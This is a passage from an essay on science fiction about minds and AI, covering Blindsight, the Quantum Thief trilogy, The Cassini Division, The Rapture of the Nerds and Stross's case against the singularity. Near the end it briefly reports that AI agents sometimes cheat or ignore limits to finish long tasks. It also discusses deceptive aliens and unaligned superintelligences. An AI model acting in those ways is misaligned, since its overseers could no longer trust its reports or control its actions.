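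Watts took many of the novel's neurological cases from *Being No One* (2003), by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He called it the toughest book he had ever read, and he hadn't finished it. Metzinger argued that the brain builds a model of the whole organism but can't recognise it as a model, and so has the experience of being a self. The self could then be an illusion and still be useful, since Metzinger thought of the self-model as a tool that helps an organism control its behaviour.

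The best evidence for Watts's second claim seemed to arrive while *Blindsight* was being copy-edited. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues asked people to choose among imaginary cars with many good and bad features. People who spent a few minutes solving puzzles before choosing did better than those who spent that time thinking about the cars. Watts added the study to his notes. In a later blog post, *False Prophecy*, he said that most of the evidence had appeared only after he wrote the book, and that he might have thrown a dart over his shoulder and hit a bullseye. By then psychologists called the effect found in the car study the unconscious thought advantage.

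The advantage probably doesn't exist. In *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions supposed to favour the advantage most, and found no benefit. They also pooled earlier experiments and found that the effect had appeared only in studies too small to be reliable. Small studies often produce large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than the failures. People may still do a great deal of thinking unconsciously, but there is no good evidence that they make better decisions after being distracted than after deliberating.

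Some of Sarasti's other examples are better. Skilled pianists can play worse when they think about their fingers, and pain distracts people from other dangers. But these examples show that attention can be misdirected, and the same pianists needed attention to learn the piece. Sarasti replies that machines learn without being conscious, which returns the argument to the first claim.

Watts also cited an experiment in which fruit flies bred for better learning competed poorly for food. He conceded that this showed a disadvantage of intelligence, not of consciousness. To measure the disadvantage of consciousness alone, someone would have to compare a conscious brain with an unconscious one that did exactly the same work, and nobody knows how to find or make such a pair.

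### Whether evolution would remove it

James objects that natural selection would have eliminated anything as harmful as Sarasti describes. Sarasti answers that evolution keeps whatever is good enough to beat the available alternatives. On this view, humans are like flightless birds on a remote island, successful only because no better competitor has landed.

As evidence, Cunningham says that orangutans reliably recognise themselves in mirrors, while chimpanzees, which have larger brains for their size, do so only about half the time. He suggests that chimpanzees had started to lose self-awareness. In his notes, Watts confirms the figures but admits that the pattern appears only "if you squint". Chimpanzees didn't descend from orangutans, so a difference between the two species doesn't show which way either is evolving. An animal may also fail a mirror test because it doesn't care about the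 mark on its face.

A rough calculation shows how demanding the third claim is. Suppose an inherited change removed consciousness, left every ability intact, and gave its carriers one per cent more descendants per generation than other people.

- At the start, one person in 10,000 has the change, so carriers are outnumbered by about 10,000 to one.
- Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01.
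- For 99 per cent of people to be carriers, the ratio has to grow by a factor of nearly a million, which takes about 1,400 generations.
- At 25 years per generation, that is about 35,000 years.

Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, so a heritable loss of consciousness would have had plenty of time to spread. If consciousness reduces fitness by even one per cent, then either no such loss has ever occurred or it would also remove useful abilities. Sarasti's island explains the absence of outside competitors, but in this case the competition would have come from other humans.

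In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson, who then believed that conscious experience has no effects of its own, compared it to the weight of a polar bear's coat. The weight is a disadvantage, but evolution can't remove it without losing the warmth. If consciousness is similarly inseparable from useful brain functions, it could be harmful and still last as long as they do.

The third claim is easier to believe about minds that people design. Evolution has to reach each new form through small changes that work, while an engineer can start again with a different kind of machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future society full of economic and technological marvels in which no one is conscious, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society if unconscious systems worked more cheaply than conscious ones, since buyers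 would have no reason to prefer the conscious ones. Amanda Bates, the soldier on Theseus, considers whether people might make themselves unconscious again to compete with the scramblers, and decides that it wouldn't be much of a victory.

### Rorschach and language models

Rorschach learned to speak by finding patterns in human messages, and it talks fluently about things it has never experienced. This is why, since chatbots arrived, people often cite the novel when they argue about whether language models understand anything. Unlike Rorschach, a current model would probably ask what a Hobblinite is, and so would pass the test that Rorschach failed. It has also learned from a huge amount of writing about love, grief and sunsets, which a scrambler would reject as an attack.

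This makes it hard to learn anything from a model's statements about itself. A system trained on human writing will produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. Its denials are no more reliable, because developers can train it to deny being conscious.

Watts returned to the subject in "Conscious AI Is the Second-Scariest Kind", a March 2024 essay for *The Atlantic*. He discussed the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains work to minimise surprise. In one version, consciousness appears when predictions fail and habits no longer suffice. This gives consciousness a function, which it mostly lacks in the novel, but a mind that predicted its surroundings perfectly would hardly need it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion similarly concluded that a superintelligence might be conscious and still deal with people automatically, much as a person walks without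 thinking about each step.

The reader who called the premise dangerous worried that people who believe intelligence doesn't need self-awareness will expect AI to remain a useful tool with no goals of its own. The novel doesn't support that expectation, because its scramblers have no experiences but still pursue goals, deceive the crew and plan several moves ahead. A developer who proved that a system felt nothing would learn very little about whether it was safe.

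Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who has written about the novel's themes for years, argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious or is likely to find out soon. The main theories conflict. Under global workspace theory, a computer could be conscious if its parts shared information in the right way. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of the hardware affect one another, so an ordinary digital computer has almost none, whatever program it runs. Other theories require a living body. Researchers test these theories mostly on humans, who can report what they experience, and a theory that works for humans may not apply to a machine that is built differently.

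Schwitzgebel also warns against treating humanlike behaviour as evidence of consciousness when a system has been designed to imitate humans. But imitation doesn't rule out consciousness either. If people wrongly assume that AI systems feel nothing, they could repeat James's experiments on a vast scale. They may also sacrifice human interests to protect machines that they wrongly believe can feel and that have no interests of their own.

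His uncertainty also means that language models can't settle Watts's first claim. The programs they write prove that intelligence doesn't need consciousness only to someone already sure that the models are unconscious, while anyone who thinks consciousness comes with certain abilities can take those programs as a reason to suspect that the models have some.

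## The Quantum Thief: the Sobornost and its copied founders

Most of the machines in Hannu Rajaniemi's trilogy run on copies of human minds, so the characters rarely ask whether a machine is conscious, but they enslave the copies anyway. Rajaniemi, a Finnish physicist who writes in English, published *The Quantum Thief* in 2010, *The Fractal Prince* in 2012 and *The Causal Angel* in 2014. The hero is Jean le Flambeur, a thief modelled on Arsène Lupin, the gentleman burglar of Maurice Leblanc's stories. Mieli, a warrior from the comets at the edge of the solar system, breaks him out of a virtual prison because her employer, Joséphine Pellegrini, wants him to steal something.

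Pellegrini is one of the seven Founders of the Sobornost, a collective of billions of uploads. It dominates the inner solar system from planet-sized spheres of computronium called guberniyas. The novels call an upload a gogol, after Nikolai Gogol's *Dead Souls* (1842), in which a swindler buys dead serfs who still count as property on the tax rolls.

### Ranks, awe and passwords

Most of the Founders were scientists in the 2060s, when uploading was new. Each Founder has since made millions of copies, which form a copyclan. A copy of the Founder Matjek Chen, for example, is called "a chen". The copies branched off at different times, and how many of the Founder's key memories each one has depends on its job (Goldschlager 2012, *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy*).

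Rank depends on age, and gogols owe the earlier copies of a Founder *xiao*, the Chinese word for the respect due to parents. According to TV Tropes, the Founders have also programmed every mind in the collective, including their own later copies, to feel religious awe towards them. They therefore have no need to win over or frighten their subjects, which earlier tyrants had to do.

The Founders also need to know which copies to trust, but they can't rely on digital keys or passwords, which anyone can copy or extract. Gwern explains in *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* that they use Founder codes instead. Each code is a memory of whatever fixed that Founder's deepest wish. Chen's is the assassination of his father, which left him determined to abolish death. Pellegrini's is her last thought as she was uploaded, a wish that le Flambeur would come back to her. On this reading, anyone who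 wants what a Founder wants counts as that Founder, so the Founders can never allow themselves to want anything else. The codes still aren't secure, since le Flambeur gets hold of one and uses it to control virtual worlds.

A Founder can edit a mind when awe isn't enough. In the opening chapter, published as Reactor's *The Quantum Thief (Excerpt)* (2011), Mieli returns from the prison unsure whether she is still the same person. She could use an implant to remove the feeling, but a warrior of her people wouldn't do that. The pellegrini she serves touches her cheek and removes it without asking. Mieli almost cries with relief, then waits for orders.

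Having so many copies also makes any one of them easy to threaten. When le Flambeur tells Mieli that prison has made him too virtuous to steal, she orders her ship to throw him out and says she will fetch another of him, since several million remain in the prison. He quickly admits that he still has some selfish impulses.

### What the gogols do

Gogols do most of the jobs that ordinary software does elsewhere, such as analysing intelligence, running machinery and guiding weapons. In a battle in *The Fractal Prince*, the commander sees through the eyes of all his copies, including the minds inside tiny missiles. A ghost gun fires gogols that try to hack into whatever they hit. Only the first copy of someone has any standing as a person, and the Sobornost cuts and splices later copies to suit the job.

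The commander is a copy of the Founder Sumanguru, and he uses copies of himself as ammunition. He doesn't mind losing them as long as others remain. In *Accelerando*, Manfred defends the uploaded kittens by asking Pamela to imagine herself in their place. That argument wouldn't move the commander, because a rule that you should treat uploads as you would treat yourself gives them little protection from someone who treats himself this way.

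### How a Founder goes to war with himself

By the third book the Sobornost is in a civil war, and some Founders are fighting copies of themselves. Members of a copyclan merge their memories when they meet, which keeps them alike, but distance makes this harder. If two guberniyas were a light-hour apart and their minds ran a thousand times faster than ours, a message would take six weeks of their time to arrive, and the reply another six.

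Even perfect copies can be enemies if they want something only one of them can have. Any number of chens could work together to abolish death, because it doesn't matter which of them succeeds. But two pellegrinis who each want le Flambeur to return to *her* are rivals because they are the same. So are copies who each want to rule. The Founder codes make the rivalry worse by preventing either copy from giving up what they both want.

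### Why the Founders fear the Dragons

The Sobornost relies on human minds because its attempt to improve on them failed. That attempt produced the Dragons, which have no consciousness and no "self loop", according to a fan glossary, *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur*. Gwern describes them as superintelligences that sacrifice every human value for power and growth. All the powers of the solar system avoid making such minds and treat them much like nuclear weapons. Having to contain the existing Dragons may be one reason the Sobornost hasn't conquered everyone else. In *The Fractal Prince*, Chen's Dragons eat the Earth.

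The Founders' methods of control all depend on human feelings. A Dragon has no self that could feel awe or fear deletion, and no treasured memory that could prove its loyalty, so the Founders can only lock it up.

Rajaniemi has said that he doesn't necessarily expect non-human AI to be like this. SelfAwarePatterns' *A darker vision of the post singularity* (2015) reports that he called the Dragons a useful plot device for keeping the story among human-like characters. Vinge's Zones serve the same purpose through physics, while Rajaniemi's version depends on everyone's restraint, which fails as soon as one Founder decides to use a Dragon.

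The restraint also has victims, because if skilled work requires a mind and every mind must come from a human, each new ship or missile creates a demand for slaves. That premise has aged as badly as the similar one behind Vinge's Focus.

### The Common Task

The Sobornost's creed comes from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian whose ideas gave rise to Russian cosmism. Fedorov thought humanity had a duty to overcome death, use science to bring back everybody who had ever lived, and then settle other worlds. He called this the common task. The Russian Art Archive notes that he wanted the dead back in material form, not merely as souls.

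*Posthumanism for Regular Humans Trapped in an Inhuman World*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes Fedorov as a conservative Orthodox Christian. A contributor to e-flux considers his religious ideas deeply heretical, because in them people would resurrect the dead themselves rather than wait for God. Both may be right, since a devout man can propose something his church couldn't accept.

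Rajaniemi's Founders turn Fedorov's project into the Great Common Task, which is to upload every mind and preserve it for ever. They have little use for matter, so they drop the bodily resurrection Fedorov wanted. They also reject quantum technology, because a quantum state can't be copied and its loss would be permanent. The duty that Fedorov thought the living owed their ancestors becomes a gogol's duty to the Founders.

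The name Sobornost is ironic. In the nineteenth century, the Russian religious thinker Aleksei Khomyakov and his followers used *sobornost* to mean the unity of believers who agree freely, out of love. Rajaniemi's Sobornost has unity without freedom, a fault Khomyakov attributed to the Catholic Church.

In the trilogy's history, the Fedorovist movement began by trying to free enslaved uploads. Sumanguru escaped from an upload camp at eleven and grew up to destroy the gogol trade in central Africa, yet he became a ruler of the largest slave society in the solar system. He could have been sincere in both roles. If death is the worst thing that can happen, an immortal slave is better off than a free person who will die, and uploading people by force is a rescue. Inoshiro came close to this reasoning in *Diaspora*.

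Gwern reports that Rajaniemi found cosmism through blog posts in the mid-2000s and discussed it with Stross, who has tried to trace Western transhumanism back to Fedorov.

### The Dilemma Prison

Le Flambeur's prison is a grid of millions of cells. He and a neighbour each have a gun and must decide whether to shoot. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In Locus' *Hannu Rajaniemi Posthuman Utopias* (2014), an interview, Rajaniemi said the idea came from Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. The novel describes the payoffs only in words, but the scores Axelrod used fit them well:

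| | Neighbour holds fire | Neighbour shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner holds fire** | 3 points each | Prisoner 0, neighbour 5 |
| **Prisoner shoots** | Prisoner 5, neighbour 0 | 1 point each |

Whatever the neighbour does, the prisoner scores more by shooting. He gets 5 points instead of 3 if the neighbour doesn't shoot, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour does. The neighbour is in the same position, so they both shoot and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had shot.

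In each round, a prisoner plays against four neighbours. If he outscores them, the prison erases them and replaces them with copies of him. In the round that opens the novel, le Flambeur and a warmind, a military gogol, shoot each other twice, which would give him 2 points. Mieli ignores him, and he gets another 3 because the prison counts that as cooperation. Then he trusts what looks like another copy of himself, and it shoots him. He finishes with 5 points, and would have had 8 if it had cooperated.

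Cooperation is supposed to evolve in the prison because prisoners meet repeatedly. Suppose one prisoner who always shoots has four neighbours who play tit-for-tat, which means they hold their fire in the first game and then copy the other player's last move. Those neighbours' other neighbours also play tit-for-tat.

- After one game with each neighbour, the shooter has 4 × 5 = 20 points. Each of his neighbours has 0 from him and 3 × 3 = 9 from the others, so the shooter spreads.
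- After ten games, the shooter has 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points from each neighbour, or 56 in all. Each neighbour has 9 from him and 3 × 30 = 90 from the others, or 99 in all, so the shooter is the one who disappears.

With these scores, three games are already enough for the neighbours to win, by 29 points to 28.

Tit-for-tat can also lock players into repeated retaliation. The warmind uses it and has shot le Flambeur fourteen thousand times, partly because he keeps trying to trick it. He could make peace by holding his fire once while it shot him. He would lose 1 point in that game but gain 2 in every later one, if he survived to play them.

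The false copy is the All-Defector, a prisoner that always shoots and takes on the appearance of whichever opponent it faces. Tit-for-tat works only if players can recognize opponents they have met before, so the All-Defector's disguise means it is never punished for defecting.

The wardens, called Archons, also change each prisoner's mind slightly whenever he dies, and the game selects the changes that help. The Archons regard this as education, but it improves the population by destroying most of the prisoners. It also can't distinguish a kind prisoner from one who has learned that kindness is rewarded. Even so, it seems to work on le Flambeur. In *The Causal Angel* he learns that an earlier, more ruthless version of himself arranged the imprisonment, hoping to come out good enough to use the Kaminari Jewel, a device that can rewrite the laws of physics but rejects users with unworthy motives.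 The reformed le Flambeur is horrified by his old self and refuses to follow the plan.

### The zoku and the Oubliette

The Sobornost's main rivals are the zoku, communities descended from online gaming clans. Each zoku has a purpose, such as managing traffic, and its members earn status by serving it, as players earn levels in a game. Their status is stored in jewels as entanglement, a connection between quantum particles. Rajaniemi told Locus that he had wondered what a thief could steal in a society without scarcity. He chose quantum states because they can't be copied.

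Some readers accused Rajaniemi of using entanglement to send messages faster than light, which is impossible. Gwern defends him, pointing out that the zoku use entanglement only to coordinate. A standard example of such coordination is a game in which a referee gives each of two separated players a random 0 or 1, and each answers with a 0 or 1. If both received a 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. Without entanglement, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time. With it, they can win about 85 per cent of the time, even though neither learns anything about what the other received.

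Members can use their entanglement to make requests of the zoku's collective will, or volition, but must also help to grant the requests of others. As members gain influence over the volition, it gains more control over them, until elders have hardly any choices left. *The Causal Angel (Excerpt)* (Rajaniemi, 2014) shows how the system can be abused. Le Flambeur secretly causes a traffic conflict, earns a promotion for solving it, and uses a fraudulent contract to collect more entanglement. The zoku that runs the spaceways then has to divert a ship he is chasing onto a slower route. Zoku members still seem much better off than gogols, since they can join several zokus and leave them, but the elders end up destroying Mars.

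Until then, Mars is home to the Oubliette, a walking city where an encryption system called gevulot lets people decide what others may see or remember of each meeting. The detective Isidore Beautrelet lost his memories of his mother when she withdrew her family's permission to keep them. Citizens also have a limited allowance of Time, which they spend as money. The city uses gogol labour too, but everyone takes a turn. When citizens run out of Time, their minds work in the city's machines for a while before returning to their bodies.

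The city depends on a false history. Its hidden rulers, the cryptarchs, have a master key to gevulot, the privacy system, and they alter people's memories during their time in the machines. The citizens remember a glorious revolution and don't know that their city began as a penal colony. Gevulot protects them from each other very well, but it also prevents them from checking what the cryptarchs have done. A film camera and a printed newspaper are among the few ways around it.

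### Tyranny by human motives

The Sobornost exploits human brains as the TechnoCore did, but its masters are people rather than machines, and they have familiar human motives. Pellegrini, for example, wants a lover back. Xuexue, now a citizen of the Oubliette, once recruited for an upload camp that needed workers by persuading parents to give up their children after natural disasters. The parents agreed because they wanted their children to live.

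Uploading makes people with such motives much more powerful. Slave owners used to need guards, and their slaves grew old, escaped or rebelled, but the owner of a gogol can restore yesterday's obedient version. Dictators eventually died, and they depended on soldiers who might refuse an order, whereas a Founder never needs an heir and can fill an army with copies of himself. In a 2010 paper for the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman made the related suggestion that groups of copies willing to be deleted for the group's sake could outcompete everyone else.

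Kind people are also tempted to edit the uploads in their care. In *The Causal Angel*, le Flambeur is looking after an upload of Chen as a four-year-old, who asks whether they are both dead. He could roll the boy back a few days to make him forget the question, and only his conscience stops him. The cryptarch who secretly rules the Oubliette is another copy of le Flambeur, so the same man can become a tyrant when he has the key.

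None of this makes tyranny inevitable. The citizens in Egan's *Diaspora* run on much the same technology as Rajaniemi's gogols, but the laws of their polis protect them. Tyranny becomes a danger when one person is allowed to own the hardware that another person runs on.

Linking minds needn't abolish the individual either. The Conjoiners in Alastair Reynolds's Revelation Space books are humans whose brain implants let them share thoughts and sensations, but they keep their own names, memories and opinions. In *Redemption Ark* (2002), their leaders plan to flee from alien machines and leave the rest of humanity to die. Nevil Clavain, a veteran who has been a Conjoiner for centuries, disagrees and defects, which a gogol with built-in awe could hardly do. However, the leaders have kept their plans from most Conjoiners, so shared thought hasn't prevented an inner circle from forming.

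The economist Robin Hanson examined copied minds in his nonfiction book *The Age of Em* (2016). His ems are brain emulations that typically run about a thousand times faster than people. If one em does a job one per cent better than another and costs the same to run, an employer with a million vacancies would fill them all with copies of the first. Hanson therefore expected most ems to be copies of a very small number of people, perhaps a thousand or fewer. An em could also make a short-lived copy of itself, called a spur, to do a tedious afternoon's work and then end. Wages would fall, as they do for uploads in *Accelerando*, until they barely covered the cost of running a worker.

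Hanson assumed that people would learn to copy brains long before they understood them well enough to redesign them. Employers would then get obedient workers mainly by choosing whom to copy, much as the Archons do. He thought slavery would add little to an owner's profits, because an em on a subsistence wage has almost nothing to take. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objected that people would copy the most docile candidates and treat them as property. Hanson's argument about profits also applies less to owners like the Founders, who want worship and obedience, which they would not get just by employing ems at a subsistence wage.

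## The Rapture of the Nerds and Stross's case against the singularity

The Founders in Rajaniemi's trilogy make uploading the creed of an empire. Outside fiction, people have compared belief in the singularity to religion since at least 1996, most famously in the joke that it is "the rapture of the nerds". In American evangelical belief, the Rapture is the moment when the faithful vanish into heaven before the world's last troubles begin. In the nerds' version, a computer takes the place of heaven. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in an extract on the bookseller Powell's website, remembers paintings of the Rapture in the petrol stations and hardware stores of rural New Mexico, with cars crashing because their virtuous drivers had disappeared. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel called "The Rapture of the Nerds" in 2012, a year after Stross had explained why he doubted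 that anything of the kind would happen.

### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds" to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod and his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), which is roughly right. Shalizi (1999), in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, gives the novel's wording as "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), a public interview on the online forum the WELL, Stross reported that MacLeod said he had got it elsewhere, but Stross couldn't remember the source.

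The comparison is older than the novel, and some of the people who made it were believers. In November 1996, a member of the Extropians' mailing list who signed as Lyle wrote that whoever brings about the singularity will know that the idea has its roots in the Bible. Lyle meant this as a compliment to Christianity. According to *On our way to the technorapture* (Williams, 1999), the Extropians had their own joke word for what they expected, "the technorapture".

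### The Cassini Division

The runaway uploads in MacLeod's novel are the Outwarders, people who copied themselves into machines near Jupiter and then sped themselves up. According to *The Cassini Division, by Ken MacLeod* (Allbery, 2023), they took apart the moon Ganymede, made a wormhole and launched an interstellar probe that broke the known laws of physics. They also copied other people's minds by force and made the copies work on the wormhole, according to Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division*. Earth was already suffering from plagues and religious conflict, and society collapsed when viruses broadcast from Jupiter shut down nearly every computer there. The uploads then lapsed into a kind of senility.

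By the 24th century, thirty billion people live in a prosperous socialist society. The Cassini Division, the force that guards them, destroys anything that rises out of Jupiter's atmosphere. Because the posthumans there can infect any digital computer, the Division uses mechanical ones with parts a few nanometres across. Ellen May Ngwethu, one of its leaders, wants to wipe out the posthumans. Glenn (2020) explains in *Diamond Age 75 (53)* that the Division is preparing a preemptive strike against an enemy whose goals it can't understand.

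Ellen has a better case for extermination than most characters who argue for it. The Outwarders have already wrecked the Earth once, and they have evolved rapidly for untold generations since. If they recover and turn out to be hostile, humans may not get another chance to stop them. But she could use the same reasoning against any mind stronger than hers and hard to understand. The Alliance for the Defense reasons similarly in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and kills billions of people who had nothing to do with the Blight.

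Ellen's society follows a philosophy called the "true knowledge", which holds that people have the right to do whatever they have the power to do. By that principle, Ellen doesn't need to show that the posthumans deserve to die, but she also can't object to what they did to the people they enslaved. MacLeod gives reasons to think she is right and reasons to think she is wrong, and Shalizi finished the novel unsure whether she was the saviour of humanity, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

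Allbery can think of no other science fiction novel in which unmodified humans fight a fast takeoff to a standstill. They can because MacLeod doesn't assume that fast minds will be stable or want the same things. Peer's drift in *Permutation City* makes such instability plausible for one upload, and a whole society of uploads that edited themselves at high speed could easily go wrong in the same way. It would be unwise to rely on such a collapse, though, since the Outwarders did most of their damage before theirs.

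### A jury for gifts from the cloud

*The Rapture of the Nerds* is set in the late twenty-first century, after much of humanity has uploaded itself into a cloud of computers spread through the solar system. The uploads keep sending designs for new inventions to the people who stayed on Earth. According to the description Newcomb (2012) used to open the WELL interview, a sane species would ignore these "get-evolved-quick schemes", but somebody always tries one. The Tech Jury Service therefore picks people at random to examine each batch and decide which inventions to release.

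The jurors needn't be technophobes, but the hero, Huw Jones, is one. He is a Welsh potter whose parents have left for the cloud. In Locus's 2011 interview *Charles Stross*, Stross described him as a man who trusts no technology more complex than his bicycle and goes to jury service hoping to block the invention. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Rapture of the Nerds*, Huw meets a hanging judge in a wheelchair shaped like a Dalek, gets mixed up in a conspiracy, and flees to North America, where he becomes female and has to dodge fundamentalists. Later he reaches the cloud he despises and adjusts his own moods and intellect with sliders on a remote control, a household version of Peer's self-editing.

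The novel grew out of *Jury Service*, a novella that Doctorow and Stross wrote in 2002 by sending the manuscript back and forth in chunks of 500 to 1,000 words. Doctorow recalls in a note on the novella that each tried to top the other (Doctorow and Stross, 2002), which may be why the book has more jokes than argument. It mocks both Huw's disgust and the believers' solemnity, and the ghost of Ayn Rand, the novelist of radical individualism, appears near the end. Doctorow said he wanted to remind himself and his "fellow travellers" that there was something funny about their grim march to the future, and about taking 200 supplements a day to live long enough to have your head frozen.

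One participant in the WELL interview had expected something more savage. Stross answered that the first novella wasn't meant as a critique of singularitarians, people who expect a singularity and want to bring it about or steer it. He added that it is hard to attack today's dreamers in a setting where their dreams have already come true. In the satire, uploading works and superhuman minds exist, so a reader could find it funny throughout and still expect a singularity.

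Doctorow told the forum that he still felt the enthusiasm for transcendence through technology, and had belatedly noticed something religious about it. Stross had moved further from that enthusiasm. He thought *The Rapture of the Nerds* tested to destruction ideas he had written about "rather less critically" in *Accelerando*. But he called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and said it would be kind of cool if everyone uploaded into AI heaven tomorrow.

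The academic article *There and Back Again* treats Stross's earlier novel *Accelerando* as fiction that encourages belief in the singularity and in immortality by uploading. Stross also kept getting emails from readers who took him for an "extropian zealot". In June 2011 he replied to them all with a blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity*, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

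### Human-like AI

Stross admitted that he couldn't prove a singularity impossible, so he argued only that it was unlikely. His case against superintelligent AI runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence grew out of the human body, and evolution kept it because it helped people survive.
3. People who pay for machines want work from them. They have no use for a machine that sleeps, gets lazy or emotional, or has motives of its own.
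4. They will therefore build machines that do human-like tasks without being like humans, and the route to superintelligence stays closed.
5. If somebody did come close to making a conscious machine, people would ask whether switching it off was murder, and governments might restrict the research as they restrict research on embryos.

Stross also described an AI that people might prefer, one whose sense of self is attached to the person it serves, so that it perceives that person's needs as its own. The novelist Karl Schroeder had suggested the idea, and Stross used it in his novel *Rule 34*. He thought such an AI would be no more likely to start improving itself than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride away. He expected the machines of the future to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

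Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em*, replied to Stross on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In the post, *Stross on Singularity*, he called Stross "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He said most thoughtful believers in a singularity would agree that programmers will try to make AI helpful and leave out human failings. This leaves open when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, and whether the improvement will happen in one place or across the whole economy. Hanson himself had just published an essay against a sudden takeoff, which Stross had linked to.

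Several LessWrong readers thought that Stross had confused being intelligent with being like a person. A system needn't care about itself to value becoming smarter, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. One reader argued that the household machine Stross expected, which would clean, shop, drive, and recognise when its owner was having a heart attack, would already have most of what it needed to reason about other things. Stross's prediction also depends on everybody choosing not to build a self-interested AI. A commenter on his blog said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build one tomorrow if they knew how.

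By late 2026 the third step looks mostly right and the fourth wrong. Companies did build AI to be helpful, and they left out human needs such as sleep. But the machines became general without them. The same models write software, prove theorems and do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Good's argument requires only that last ability, so it applies equally well to a machine that is nothing like a person.

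The point about motives has also aged badly. People who give AI agents long jobs want them to keep pursuing the goal when nobody is watching, so developers train them to do that. Agents trained this way sometimes cheat or ignore limits to finish, which requires no human-like wish to rebel. Ramez Naam, another novelist, made a related argument on Stross's blog a few years later, and it is among the claims from this debate that have aged worst. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he wrote that very little work on strong AI was happening because there was a lack of incentives.

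Machines that speed up AI research are at least the beginning of a slow takeoff, which Stross ruled out. He also ruled out a sudden one, and no AI has yet made itself godlike overnight. Nobody knows whether these machines are conscious, so his fifth step remains untested.

### Uploading and simulation

Stross's second argument is that uploading, though not obviously impossible, would face religious opposition and wouldn't suit us very well. A working upload would suggest that the mind is physical, which contradicts the belief in an immortal soul. Believers could answer that the upload is a soulless copy, or that the machine has trapped the soul, but either way they would see uploading as an outrage. Stross expected "a holy war to end holy wars" before many people uploaded.

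A Christian commenter replied that his religion had long been able to imagine intelligent beings without souls, such as dwarfs. LessWrong readers pointed out that largely secular countries such as Japan or China could develop uploading, and that fierce opposition to abortion hasn't ended the practice. Stross was probably right to expect a bitter argument, but opposition in some countries wouldn't stop uploading everywhere.

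Stross's other objection was that human minds evolved to live in bodies. He quoted Moravec's 1993 essay "Pigs in Cyberspace", which likens an upload with a simulated body to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Every interaction with data would have to be translated into something the upload could see or touch, which would cost money. LessWrong readers answered that uploads could gradually retrain their senses. Hanson agreed that unmodified uploads would lose in the long run, but asked how long that would take.

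The third argument concerns a 2003 paper in which Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to simulate its ancestors in detail, almost none of those that survive choose to do so, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. Stross suspected that anyone able to run one wouldn't be interested in ancestors as primitive as us. He also asked whether a person who simulated a history containing a genocide would be guilty of genocide.

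Hanson replies that a lack of interest in simulating ancestors helps Stross only if it is very nearly universal. If there will be 10¹⁸ future minds, and only one in a million ever simulates a single ancestor's life, there will be 10¹² simulated lives, or ten for each of the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. But the number of future minds is pure supposition, and no observation from inside a good enough simulation could settle the matter. One LessWrong reader wondered why Stross had included the simulation argument, since hardly anybody treats it as a reason to expect a singularity.

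Stross seems to answer that he was writing partly about how to live. He concluded that it would be unwise to plan on any of the three arriving in one's lifetime. This is sensible advice about uploading and simulations even for someone who rejects his reasoning about AI.

### What the religious comparison can explain

On the WELL, Stross said he had slowly realised that singularitarian belief was "structurally isomorphic" with millenarian Christianity, apart from the worship of Jesus. Millenarians expect a sudden and total transformation of the world, usually soon. He made the charge again in a talk, *dude you broke the future* (2018), where he called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and complained that its story kept relying on the step "and then a miracle happens". The two beliefs do match closely:

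| Millenarian Christianity | Belief in a singularity | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the age is near | Takeoff is near | The reasons come from computing, not scripture |
| The dead rise in new bodies | Frozen or scanned people live again | Somebody has to build the equipment |
| God rules | A superintelligence rules | People make it, and it may not care about them |
| The faithful go to heaven | Uploads live on in computers | Admission doesn't depend on faith |

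The comparison with the Rapture helps explain the singularity movement. It suggests why forecasts of a marvellous future so often fall within the forecaster's own lifetime, a pattern Kevin Kelly of *Wired* has observed. It also helps explain the readers Stross called the "cheerleader squad", who demanded to know how many femtoseconds remained until they could upload. Lanier worried that, just as people who expect the Rapture may not put much effort into this world's problems, engineers who expect a singularity may stop designing technology for the people who use it now.

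Something like this happened on the Extropians' list in December 1996, when an unnamed critic wrote that the singularity had all the earmarks of an idea that leads to "cultishness, and passivity". Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, denied that he got his views from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He said they came from his experience of how hard it is to understand someone smarter. He wasn't passive either, since he wanted to create superhuman minds as soon as possible. But he thought there was no point in discussing any problem that such minds would face, because they would solve it in seconds. He also put off the question of whether they would be ethical in this way. He thought the answer was "of course", though he later became one of the best-known people arguing the opposite.

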